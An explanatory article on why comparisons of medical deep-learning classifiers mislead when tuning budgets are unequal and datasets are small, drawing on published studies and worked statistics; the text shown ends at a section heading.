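# Why unequal hyperparameter tuning and small datasets make accuracy comparisons between medical deep-learning models unreliable

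## How medical image classifiers are trained, tuned and compared

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a skin lesion, and scores how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Since about 2012, researchers have mostly built these programs as convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which the review *Developments in Deep Learning Artificial Neural Network Techniques for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) calls the dominant technique for diagnostic images. In many papers, researchers train several CNNs on one collection of images and rank them by accuracy, the share of test images each classifies correctly. Readers naturally take the top-ranked CNN to be the best one.

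A model can also rank first for reasons that have little to do with its design. Its developers may have tuned it more than they tuned its rivals. The images on which they based a choice may have happened to suit it, or the test set may have been so small that two or three lucky answers decided the ranking. Training the same model again might have produced a lower score. If X-rays of the same child are in both the training and the test data, the model may score well partly because it recognises the child. Small datasets make most of these problems worse, and medical datasets are usually small. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) cites a list of sixteen "large" open collections that range from 267 to 65,000 subjects, whereas datasets of everyday photographs can hold millions of images.

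### From image to score

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values, typically from 0 to 255. A CNN passes this grid through a stack of layers. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) sorts these layers into three main types. Convolution layers slide small grids of numbers, called kernels, across the image and compute how closely each patch matches the kernel's pattern. Pooling layers shrink the result. Fully connected layers at the end combine the remaining values into a score for each diagnosis. The numbers inside the kernels and the final layers are the network's weights, and the layout of the layers is its architecture. ResNet50, a popular architecture, has about 23 million weights.

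Training means finding good values for those weights. The program runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the scores get further from the true labels. It then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects the loss (backpropagation) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss (gradient descent), as Yamashita and colleagues describe. One pass through all the training images is called an epoch, and training usually takes tens of epochs.

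A few thousand X-rays are not much data for fitting millions of weights, so most medical studies use transfer learning. They start with weights already fitted to ImageNet, a collection of over a million everyday photographs, and adapt the network. They can freeze the ImageNet weights and train only new final layers, or they can also train some of the ImageNet weights, which is called fine-tuning. Roy Choudhury (2026) tried both with three architectures in *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays*, and fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.4 to 6.5 percentage points.

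### Hyperparameters and the search for good ones

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. If it is too high, the weights overshoot good values, and if it is too low, training ends before they reach them. Other hyperparameters are the batch size, the number of epochs and the optimizer, the rule for turning the loss into weight changes (commonly Adam, RMSProp or SGD). Dropout switches off a random share of units during training to stop the network from memorising its training images. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values.

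The number of possible configurations grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. In *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Buturović (2026) tuned ten hyperparameters at once, including the learning rate, the dropout rate, the optimizer and several controls on augmentation, the random distortion of training images. Even three values for each would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 configurations, each requiring its own training run. Buturović tried 50 configurations per search on the medical datasets. This number is the tuning budget, which can also be measured in computing hours or human work.

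Researchers choose what to try in four main ways:

- In a manual search, they adjust settings by hand until the results look good. How long they keep at it often goes unrecorded.
- A grid search tries every combination of a few listed values. Nothing in it is random, but Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, point out that the range and the step size are arbitrary choices in themselves.
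- A random search draws configurations by lot. If only the learning rate matters, nine runs on a three-by-three grid test just three learning rates, while nine random draws test nine. The price is that the result depends on which configurations came up, as *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes.
- A Bayesian search uses the scores so far to estimate which settings do well, and picks the next configuration accordingly. Buturović's search was of this type.

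### Three sets of data, and cross-validation

A network with millions of weights can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, so researchers hold some images back. They fit the weights on the training set, then use the validation set to compare configurations and often to decide when to stop training. The test set should be used only once, at the end, to measure the result. Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend never using test data to choose hyperparameters, because test data used to select a model no longer give an independent measure of its performance.

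Validation sets can be very small. The most widely used public release of children's pneumonia X-rays came with 5,216 training images, 624 test images and only 16 validation images, so classifying one more validation image correctly raises validation accuracy by 6.25 percentage points. Roy Choudhury instead split the 5,216 training images into 4,172 for training, 521 for validation and 523 for testing.

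Cross-validation makes fuller use of limited data. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the images into five parts, trains five models, each on a different four of the parts, scores each model on the part left out, and averages the scores. Every image helps to judge the configuration, but each configuration takes five training runs instead of one, so Buturović's 50 trials took 250 runs. Researchers can use cross-validation to choose hyperparameters or to estimate final performance. Doing both soundly requires nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire hyperparameter search inside each outer training set so that the outer held-out images never influence the search.

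Some medical fields use cross-validation more than others. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) cites an analysis of 10,963 healthcare studies of machine learning, fewer than 14% of which reportedly used it. Cross-validation is more common in Alzheimer's research, where the review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) found that about half of the studies it covered used ordinary cross-validation and 29% used a single fixed split.

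### What the measures measure

Two of Roy Choudhury's models with frozen ImageNet weights show why the choice of measure matters. The test set contained 388 X-rays with pneumonia and 135 without.

| | Frozen ResNet50 | Frozen EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, detected | 370 | 345 |
| Pneumonia, missed | 18 | 43 |
| Normal, recognised as normal | 116 | 130 |
| Normal, false alarm | 19 | 5 |
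| Accuracy | 92.9% | 90.8% |
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 88.9% |
| Specificity | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| AUROC | 0.977 | 0.983 |

The top four rows form each model's confusion table. Accuracy is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly, which for ResNet50 is (370 + 116) / 523. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model detects, here 370 / 388, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it identifies as healthy, here 116 / 135. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of sensitivity and specificity.

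ResNet50 wins on accuracy and EfficientNet on balanced accuracy, and the reason is the mix of patients. If *p* is the share of diseased cases in the test set, then

accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity.

Here *p* is 0.74, so accuracy gives sensitivity, ResNet50's strength, nearly three times the weight of specificity. With the same sensitivities and specificities, the accuracy ranking of the two models would reverse if fewer than about 62% of the children had pneumonia. A useless model that labelled every image as pneumonia would reach 74% accuracy on this dataset, but only 50% balanced accuracy.

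All four of these percentages also depend on a threshold. The network returns a score, and someone must decide how high it has to be to count as a positive diagnosis. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) observes that a score of 0.51 may or may not be enough. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one. Suppose that two diseased cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The diseased case scores higher in three of the four diseased-healthy pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy on the same cases is 50% with a threshold of 0.5 and 75% with a threshold of 0.3. Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, it does not show how many patients a clinic would miss at the threshold it uses.

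### A typical comparison: sixty models for pneumonia

In *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) for Pneumonia Classification on Pediatric Chest Radiographs*, Saboo, Kapse and Prasanna (2023) looked for the best CNN and hyperparameters for detecting pneumonia in children aged one to five. They shuffled 5,863 X-rays from a medical centre in Guangzhou, China, and used 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. They used five architectures with frozen ImageNet weights and new layers on top. They trained each architecture on the same grid of twelve configurations, making sixty models in total. The grid covered three optimizers, two batch sizes and two dropout rates (the higher one is 0.7 in the abstract and 0.8 in the methods), but did not include the learning rate.

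| CNN | Layers | Test accuracy | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 0.879 | 0.942 |
| VGG16 | 16 | 0.875 | 0.949 |
| InceptionResNetV2 | 449 | 0.875 | 0.952 |
| DenseNet169 | 338 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| DenseNet121 | 242 | 0.825 | 0.929 |

Saboo and colleagues reported that VGG19 was the most accurate model and recommended it for use in radiology, but it ranked fourth of five by AUROC. Its lead in accuracy, 0.879 to 0.875, amounts to roughly two X-rays in a test set of about 586 images, a tenth of the 5,863 in the dataset.

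They also chose the best model by its accuracy on the test images. The paper mentions a validation set but doesn't describe using it to choose between configurations. The same 586 X-rays therefore seem to have been used both to select the best of sixty models and to measure its reported accuracy, which tends to inflate the selected model's score.

The study's linear regression across all sixty results gives VGG19 a clear advantage in accuracy over DenseNet121 (p < 0.001). But the regression compares each architecture only with DenseNet121, the weakest, and doesn't test VGG19 against the other top performers, VGG16 and InceptionResNetV2. All sixty scores also come from one split of the images, so the p-values don't measure how the ranking would change with other patients. The broader conclusion that simpler networks do better fits poorly with the study's results table, where the deepest network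 has the highest AUROC and ties for second in accuracy.

The advice to avoid DenseNet121 also looks unreliable. Roy Choudhury's DenseNet121, again with frozen weights and X-rays from the same Guangzhou collection, reached 94.5% and beat the two other frozen networks in that study. The gap between DenseNet121's two results, 82.5% and 94.5%, is more than twice the gap between the best and worst architectures in the sixty-model study. The test images, added layers and training settings all differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of any single choice, but it does suggest that other choices can matter more than the architecture.

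### A better model or a better method?

A ranking like this one might be used to judge which of several finished models will classify new patients more accurately, or which architecture or training method will tend to produce the more accurate model when used again. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguished these questions with two examples. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and builds it into the machine, so it needs that particular classifier to be good. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter needs a good learning method, because the filter will retrain itself on each customer's mail.

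In symbols, let A(*g*) be the accuracy that a finished model *g* would have over the whole population of patients. To compare two finished models is to ask whether A(*g*₁) exceeds A(*g*₂). The weights no longer change, so the main uncertainty is which patients happened to be in the test set, and enough test cases will settle the matter for that population. A method *F* is something else: a procedure that turns a training set *D* and some chance elements ξ, such as the initial weights, into a model *F*(*D*, ξ). Eve and colleagues define its quality as an average over both. They write it in terms of error, and in terms of accuracy it reads

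A(*F*) = E[ A(*F*(*D*, ξ)) ],

where E is the average over all training sets of a given size and all values of the chance elements.

A single training run gives only one sample of a method's accuracy, which varies between runs. A larger test set measures that run's accuracy more precisely but doesn't show how much the accuracy of other runs would differ. To compare methods, researchers have to train each one repeatedly. Raschka (2018) warns in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* that the standard tests for comparing two models do not account for variation between training sets, which matters most when those sets are small.

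Eve and colleagues also count the hyperparameter search as part of the method being compared, provided that the search uses only training data. If one CNN gets fifty tuning trials and another is left at its default settings, the result therefore compares two combinations of architecture and tuning, and it gives little evidence about the architectures themselves.

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) call the uncertainty of a trained model and that of a learning procedure "distinct problems". They study trained models because those are what a hospital would use. Research papers tend to conflate the two. When Saboo and colleagues advise others to choose VGG19 with a dropout rate of 0.5, they are recommending a method, since the reader will have to train the network again. However, their evidence comes from one split of the data, and they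 report no repeated runs.

Roy Choudhury's results show that comparing architectures means little without considering the rest of the training procedure. DenseNet121 made fewer errors than ResNet50 with frozen weights (29 against 37), but more with fine-tuning (6 against 3). Fine-tuning may suit ResNet50 better, but the reversal could also be luck, because it rests on a handful of X-rays and every experiment used the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

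Chance or unequal effort can enter a comparison at each of these points:

- The collection is itself a sample of patients, and some of its labels may be wrong. Dietterich counts mislabelled cases among the sources of variation that a statistical test has to allow for.
- A random split decides which images go to training, validation and testing. It can also put one patient on both sides. Kermany (2018), in *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images*, the source of the Guangzhou X-rays, gives each file a patient number and an image number and keeps patients apart in the original split. Saboo and colleagues describe only a random shuffle.
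- Researchers decide which hyperparameters to tune, over what range and for how many trials, and they may be more generous to their own model than to the baseline, the existing model it has to beat.
- The search picks the configuration with the highest validation score, which may be a lucky one. In the worst case, overtuning, further search leads to a configuration that does worse on new patients than an earlier one.
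- Within each training run, Bouthillier and colleagues identify chance in the initial weights, the order of the images, augmentation and dropout.
- The final ranking depends on which patients are in the test set and how many there are, and on the measure and threshold that the researchers apply to them.

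## How unequal tuning decides which model wins

A hyperparameter search can raise a model's accuracy without changing its architecture. Researchers keep the best configuration they find, and the best of fifty usually beats the best of five. If researchers try fifty configurations for a new CNN and five for the baseline, the new CNN has an advantage unrelated to its design.

### The expected best of *k* trials

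Suppose a researcher draws *k* configurations at random, trains a model with each, and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. Let *V* be the score of a single random configuration. The best of *k* scores is at most *v* only if all *k* of them are, and because the draws are independent, the probability of that is P(*V* ≤ *v*)ᵏ. From this, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived the expected best score:

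E[best of *k*] = Σ *v* × [ P(*V* ≤ *v*)ᵏ − P(*V* < *v*)ᵏ ].

The sum runs over every score *v* that can occur, and the bracket is the probability that the best score is exactly *v*.

A researcher who has already run some trials can estimate P(*V* ≤ *v*) as the share of them that scored *v* or less. If five trials scored 80, 82, 85, 86 and 90%, then for *k* = 2 the probability that the best score is 90% is 1² − 0.8² = 0.36. The probabilities for 86, 85, 82 and 80% are 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. The weighted average is 86.5%, against 84.6% for a single trial. Repeating the calculation for other values of *k* gives the expected best score at each budget, with no extra training.

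The estimate is slightly too low because the formula lets the same trial come up twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that it is biased, and they derived an unbiased alternative. In the example, averaging the better score over the ten pairs of different trials gives 87.0%.

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *k* scores is μ + σ*m*ₖ, where *m*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. If two architectures are equally good, each with a mean accuracy of 85% across configurations and a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score for either will average 85% after one trial, about 89.6% after ten and about 91.7% after fifty. A researcher who tries fifty configurations of one and a single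 random configuration of the other will therefore find an average gap of 6.7 points, even though the architectures are equally good. Even ten trials against fifty produce an average gap of 2.1 points, which is larger than the gap between the first and fourth of the five architectures in Saboo and colleagues' pneumonia comparison.

The gains from extra tuning trials shrink quickly. In this example, going from one trial to ten adds 4.6 points, the next forty trials add 2.1, and another fifty add only 0.8. So leaving a baseline untuned distorts a comparison much more than giving it half as many trials as the other model.

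The chance of picking the wrong winner doesn't depend on scores following a bell curve. If two models have the same distribution of scores, and the first gets *a* trials and the second gets *b*, then each of the *a* + *b* trials is equally likely to be the best. Ignoring ties, the second model wins with probability *b* / (*a* + *b*). If the first gets ten trials and the second gets fifty, the second wins 83% of the time.

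These calculations treat a validation score as if it were the model's true accuracy. With few validation images, part of the apparent gain is luck.

### When the winner depends on the budget

Architectures also differ in how much their accuracy varies between configurations. Suppose model A averages 86% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and model B averages 84% with a standard deviation of 3.

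| Trials for each model | A: expected best | B: expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 88.6% |
| 50 | 88.2% | 90.7% |

A is ahead with up to three trials, and B is ahead from four onwards. A comparison with two trials per model would therefore favour A, and one with fifty would favour B, even though each gave both models the same budget. Both results would be correct, because A is the better choice for someone who can run only a few trials and B is better for someone who can run more.

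Dodge and colleagues found a crossing like this in real data. They ran fifty random trials each for a CNN and for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the CNN was ahead after that. Measuring the budget in trials also favors the CNN, because each of its trials took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while a logistic regression trial took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. All fifty logistic regression trials could run in the time of two CNN trials.

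A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be useful if the model with the smaller budget wins because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, giving that model more trials would not have changed the result. If the model with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the model, the budget or both. In most papers the winner is the new model, which is also the one its developers had most reason to tune.

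### Ten specialised methods against a tuned baseline

*Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022) measured how an untuned baseline can affect a ranking. It compared an ordinary CNN, trained with the standard cross-entropy loss for classification, with ten methods published between 2017 and 2021 that were intended to improve results from few training images. Most of the ten change the architecture or the loss.

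The five datasets consisted of satellite images, small photographs of everyday objects, and images of birds, medieval handwriting and skin lesions. The skin images came from ISIC 2018, a public collection with seven diagnoses. Brigato and colleagues used 80 images per diagnosis, 560 in all, for training and validation, and another 1,944 for testing. All the networks started from random weights, and those used on the same dataset shared an underlying architecture.

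Brigato and colleagues gave each method the same number of trials, 100 on three of the datasets and 250 on the other two. They searched over the learning rate, batch size, weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero during training to discourage memorising) and the method's own settings. They ran three searches per method and dataset and trained ten final models from each, so every score is an average of 30 runs. They also trained the baseline with no search, using a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which are usual values for large datasets.

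| Method | Skin lesions, balanced accuracy | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, untuned | 57.33% | 57.74% |
| Auxiliary Learning | 61.70% | 59.65% |
| Gradient penalty | 60.21% | 62.13% |
| Deep Hybrid Networks | 62.06% | 64.76% |
| Full Convolution | 57.34% | 66.85% |
| Cosine Loss | 62.42% | 67.83% |
| Dual Selective Kernel Networks | 63.41% | 68.70% |
| Cosine + Cross-Entropy Loss | 63.17% | 69.33% |
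| T-vMF Similarity | 64.60% | 69.47% |
| Distilling Visual Priors | 62.39% | 69.81% |
| Orthogonal Low-Rank Embedding | 62.80% | 69.82% |
| Baseline, tuned | 64.49% | 70.24% |
| Harmonic Networks | 69.70% | 74.00% |

Tuning raised the baseline's average score by 12.5 points and its skin-lesion score by 7.2 points. All ten methods look better than the untuned baseline, but only Harmonic Networks has a higher average than the tuned one. On skin lesions, T-vMF Similarity also beats the tuned baseline, by 0.11 points.

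Harmonic Networks, which build their filters from preset wave patterns and learn only how to combine them, performed best on all five datasets. Some differences between methods therefore remained even after careful tuning of the baseline. On skin lesions, Harmonic Networks led the tuned baseline by 5.2 points, but would have led the untuned one by 12.4.

The experiment may slightly favour the baseline. Brigato and colleagues set the number of trials and epochs after preliminary experiments with the baseline, and methods with extra hyperparameters had to search a larger space in the same number of trials. Four of the methods also scored within a point of the baseline, too close to call them worse. It is safer to conclude that nine methods had no clear advantage once the baseline was tuned with the same number of trials.

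The learning rate and weight decay that suit a small dataset can be far from the defaults. One of the searches on skin lesions selected a learning rate of 0.00069, about 145 times lower than the default, and a weight decay of 0.0416, about 400 times higher. Researchers who leave a baseline at its defaults on a few hundred medical images may be using values that work well only with far more data.

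### The forms that unequal effort takes

The simplest form of unequal tuning is to leave the baseline at its default settings. Brigato and colleagues compared some of their scores with those in the original papers, in four cases where the dataset and architecture were similar. The leads below are in percentage points.

| Method | Lead over baseline in the original paper | Lead after tuning both |
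|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | +8.2 | −1.3 |
| Harmonic Networks | +6.2 | +2.8 |
| Auxiliary Learning | +7.3 | −9.8 |
| Cosine Loss | +15.7 | −3.9 |

In all four comparisons, the baseline improved more than the proposed method did, and every proposed method except Harmonic Networks fell behind its baseline. The baseline in the Auxiliary Learning paper rose from 37.2% to 65.8%, while three of the four proposed methods stayed within a point of their published scores, presumably because their developers had already tuned them. The training samples and splits were not identical, so the exact figures are rough, but sampling differences are very unlikely to have raised all four baselines by 3 to 29 points.

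Some papers copy the published scores of competing models instead of retraining those models. *RetiWave-Mamba* (2026), which presents a new network for retinal disease, takes the results of five competing models from their original publications, on the grounds that the dataset, split and task were the same. Copying avoids careless retraining, but it also carries over whatever tuning budget, training length and image processing the original developers used, and readers of the new paper can't see these. The new network beats a standard ResNet50 by 0.79 points. In the bell-curve example above, a model gains about a point when it gets twenty tuning trials instead of ten. Accuracy probably varies less between configurations when it is already near 98%, as it was here, but the lead is still small enough for tuning to matter.

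A search can also cover more hyperparameters for one model than for another. Developers who know their own network well may search over its layer sizes and augmentation but vary only the learning rate of the baseline. Experience can also favor the baseline. If it is a popular CNN, years of practice may have shown which ranges are worth searching, so twenty trials are more likely to find good settings for it than for an unfamiliar design. Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully measure this earlier effort.

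### Training length, pretraining and hardware

Training time is a form of tuning that is easy to overlook. Angelakis (2026), in *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification*, trained six small networks on ten medical datasets with 50 images per class. Each combination was run with five random seeds, for a total of 300 runs. In each run, Angelakis used validation scores to pick the best version of the network from the first 23 epochs, and then the best version from all 47. The measure was macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score combines the share of its true cases that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct.

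The longer budget raised macro-F1 on the test images by 5.42 points on average. Macro-F1 rose in 239 runs, stayed the same in 38 and fell in 23. Each of the six networks gained at least 4.2 points on average.

| Network | 23 epochs | 47 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Compact-TransMIL | 53.34% | 57.54% |
| ZACH-Linear | 52.21% | 57.76% |
| ZACH-EuclideanProto | 52.09% | 57.21% |
| hZACH-Spherical | 50.25% | 56.64% |
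| hZACH-Poincare | 46.95% | 53.57% |
| Patch-ABMIL | 43.84% | 48.44% |

The leader changes between the two columns, but this is weak evidence that longer training changes which network is best, because the lead at 47 epochs is only 0.22 points and doesn't hold for every seed. Comparing across the columns is more informative. hZACH-Poincare ranks fifth of six when every network trains for 23 epochs, but with 47 epochs it would beat all five rivals trained for 23. A CNN that starts from ImageNet weights may gain less from extra epochs than these networks, which are not CNNs and started from random weights.

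Pretraining can affect accuracy more than any of these differences. In the skin-lesion experiment, an ordinary CNN that started from ImageNet weights and was tuned with the same kind of search reached 75.92%, 6.2 points above Harmonic Networks trained from scratch. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, trained the same networks with and without pretrained weights on retinal photographs. In grading diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, SwinV2-tiny scored 99.2% with ImageNet weights and 79.0% without, while ConvNeXtV2-tiny gained only about 4 points. A paper that pretrains its own model and trains the baseline from scratch could therefore report a gain of 4 to 20 points that is little evidence of a better architecture.

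Dataset size also matters. *nnFoundation* (2026) compares pretrained and scratch-trained versions of a network that outlines the bowel in 3D scans. It scores them by Dice, a measure of overlap with the correct outline that runs from 0 to 1. With a tenth of the training data, pretraining raised the score from 0.568 to 0.636. With all the data, the two versions scored almost the same, at 0.779 and 0.774. The gain was uneven in between, at 0.004 with a fifth of the data and 0.044 with half.

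The combined effect of such advantages is visible in segmentation, the task of outlining organs and tumours in scans. In 2018 a German group released nnU-Net, a program that automatically configures a standard CNN for each new dataset. Many later papers reported architectures that beat CNNs of this kind. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) showed that some of these papers had given their own model, but not the baseline, extra training data, pretraining, more powerful hardware, or averaging over as many as twenty networks. They then retrained the competing methods on six datasets under the same rules and found that most did not beat the 2018 program.

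U-Mamba adds a new type of layer, called Mamba, to a CNN. Isensee and colleagues switched off only the Mamba layers, and none of the six scores changed by more than 0.25 points. The original improvement had come from U-Mamba's upgraded CNN, which the baseline lacked. They also ran the same architecture, SwinUNETR, in two software frameworks. On kidney tumour scans it scored 81.3 in nnU-Net and 52.8 in the other. Hardly any two architectures in the study differ by that much within a single framework. The group has a stake in the result because it develops nnU-Net, but the test with the Mamba layers does not depend on whose baseline is best.

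Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) found something similar outside imaging when they reviewed studies that predicted patients' outcomes with both machine learning and logistic regression. They found no average difference in AUROC in the comparisons at low risk of bias, but machine learning was ahead in those at high risk.

### Why identical settings are not equal tuning

Training every model with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs can still favour one of them, because the best settings differ between models. Suppose one CNN reaches its best accuracy, 92%, with a learning rate of 0.001, while another reaches 94% with 0.0001 but only 89% with 0.001. The first wins by 3 points if the researcher trains both at 0.001, but the second wins by 2 if each uses its own best learning rate.

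The cosine loss in the small-data benchmark shows how unequal tuning can decide the winner even in an apparently careful study. Its developers tuned both their method and the cross-entropy baseline, but they varied only the learning rate and held weight decay at a small constant. Brigato and colleagues later tried a grid of learning rates and weight decays for both losses, on 1% of a standard set of everyday photographs. The cosine loss did better at six of the eight weight decays, but the baseline needed a much higher weight decay than usual to do its best. The baseline scored about 46% at common default settings and about 58% at the best point on the grid, which only a search over both hyperparameters could find. The 58% is somewhat inflated because they chose that point using the test images. Still, the grid explains the earlier result, since both methods had the same search but the fixed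 weight decay suited the cosine loss better.

The sixty-model pneumonia study has the same weakness. Saboo and colleagues used the same grid for every architecture, but it left out the learning rate, so each architecture was trained with whatever value they had fixed. If that value suited VGG19 better than DenseNet121, the twelve trials could not have shown it.

Comparing models under identical settings shows which does best for someone who intends to use exactly those settings. It also helps in experiments that change a single component, such as the Mamba layers, although removing a component may shift the best learning rate. Architectures that differ more widely each need their own hyperparameter search, over ranges that could plausibly contain their best values.

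Isensee and colleagues doubt that equal tuning budgets are enough for a fair comparison, because researchers who adapt an unfamiliar method by hand can easily do it badly, even if they run as many trials on it as on their own. They would prefer each new method to come with instructions or software for configuring it on a new dataset. This is a reasonable remedy for careless adaptation, but the comparison would then depend on how well each method's developers wrote the configuration rules.

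### Foundation models against smaller networks

The same problem has returned with foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data so that they can be adapted to many tasks. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, tested several of them in genomics, satellite imaging and time series. Simple networks, tuned and trained only on data from the task, matched or beat them in all three fields.

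The most direct test of tuning in medicine uses brain signals, not images. *EEG-FM-Audit* (Wang, Yang and Coyle, 2026) compared four foundation models with five small networks for classifying electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, and scored each model at its default settings and after a hyperparameter search. On one dataset, the task is to tell whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. EEGNet, one of the small networks, has fewer than 10,000 weights, while the foundation models have between 5.8 million and 253 million. At its defaults, EEGNet had the lowest balanced accuracy of the nine models on this task, 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. After tuning, it had the highest, 68.0%.

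On the two large clinical datasets, the best foundation models stayed ahead of the best small networks after both were tuned, by 56.2% to 48.6% on one and 80.8% to 79.7% on the other. Some models did worse after tuning, including four of the nine on the hand-movement task. The searches were also unequal. Wang and colleagues searched widely over the small networks' architecture and training settings, but used only a compact grid for the foundation models, which take a lot of compute to train and have a fixed architecture. The wider search could therefore explain part of EEGNet's rise to first place, but EEGNet's default score was still misleading, since tuning raised it by 18 points.

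RETFound is a foundation model for eye imaging with 303 million weights, pretrained on about 1.6 million retinal images. Isztl and colleagues compared it with networks a tenth of its size that were pretrained on ImageNet. RETFound came first only in grading diabetic retinopathy, with 71.2% accuracy. It scored 99.1% on macular edema, against 99.2% for SwinV2-tiny, and 97.3% on scans of the retina's layers, against 98.0% for ConvNeXtV2-tiny. They describe the training conditions as identical, but they tuned the learning rate for each architecture, which makes the comparison fairer. The small gaps are still weak evidence of which network is better, because each model was trained with one seed and the reported score is its best validation accuracy over 100 epochs.

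Yew, Lei and colleagues (2025) also tested RETFound in *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation Model*, comparing it with ResNet50 and two transformers, a newer type of network that relates distant parts of an image to one another. With all the training data, the models were about equally good at detecting eye diseases. With only 100 training images, RETFound was better at detecting diseases elsewhere in the body from eye photographs. For diabetes, its AUROC was 0.648, compared with 0.612 for ResNet50.

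That advantage is plausible, since pretraining on retinal images should help most when labelled images are scarce. But the models were trained with different settings, which leaves some doubt. RETFound trained for 50 epochs with its own learning rate and weight decay. The other three models trained for 40 epochs with batches of 16 images and a learning rate of 0.00001. With 100 images, this comes to about 250 very small changes to the weights, so ResNet50 may not have trained for long enough. A search over the learning rate and the number of epochs at each sample size would show whether the gap remains.

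Such a search is feasible on medical data. *An Explainable Transformer Model for Alzheimer's Disease Detection Using Retinal Imaging* (2025) describes a Bayesian search inside nested cross-validation, run separately for each dataset. The search tunes both the new transformer and the CNN benchmarks, using hyperparameter ranges taken from earlier studies and then widened.

### What papers reveal about their tuning

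A reader can allow for unequal tuning only if the paper reports it. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty randomly chosen papers with experiments from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing, and found that 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values. Only 14% described the search method, 10% the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. Reporting in medical imaging may be better or worse. A list of final settings can mislead because it lets someone repeat the winning run without showing how many runs it was chosen from.

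Dodge and colleagues also showed how to estimate a tuning budget that a paper didn't report. They took a published comparison of four language models, ran their own random search for each, and found how many trials each model needed before its expected best score matched the published one. The simplest baseline needed about two trials and the newly proposed model about twenty. With more trials, all four models improved substantially on their published scores, and the best model depended on the number of trials.

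## How tuning on few validation images selects lucky results

A validation score only estimates how accurate a model would be on all patients, because the validation images may happen to suit one configuration better than another. The configuration with the highest of many scores therefore tends to be both good and lucky. With few validation images, luck can account for most of the apparent gain from tuning.

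### The best of fifty equal configurations

Suppose that fifty configurations all have a true accuracy of 85%, so it makes no difference which one a researcher picks. Their validation scores will still differ. The standard error of each score, which is its typical distance from the true accuracy, is

σ = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ),

where *p* is the true accuracy and *n* is the number of validation images. With 100 images, σ is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036, or 3.6 points. If the errors in the fifty scores are independent, the highest score will on average be 2.25 standard errors above the mean, at about 93%. The researcher would see a gain of 8 points from tuning, but on new patients the chosen model would be 85% accurate, like all the others.

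| Validation images | Standard error | Excess, best of 10 | Excess, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 5.5 points | 8.0 points |
| 500 | 1.6 points | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 5,000 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

Halving the excess requires four times as many images, because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*. The number of trials matters less, since going from ten to fifty trials raises the excess by less than half.

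The Guangzhou pneumonia X-ray dataset is an extreme case, with only 16 validation images. A model with a true accuracy of 85% has a 7.4% chance (0.85¹⁶) of classifying all 16 correctly. Among fifty such models with independent errors, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

### How much of the gain is real

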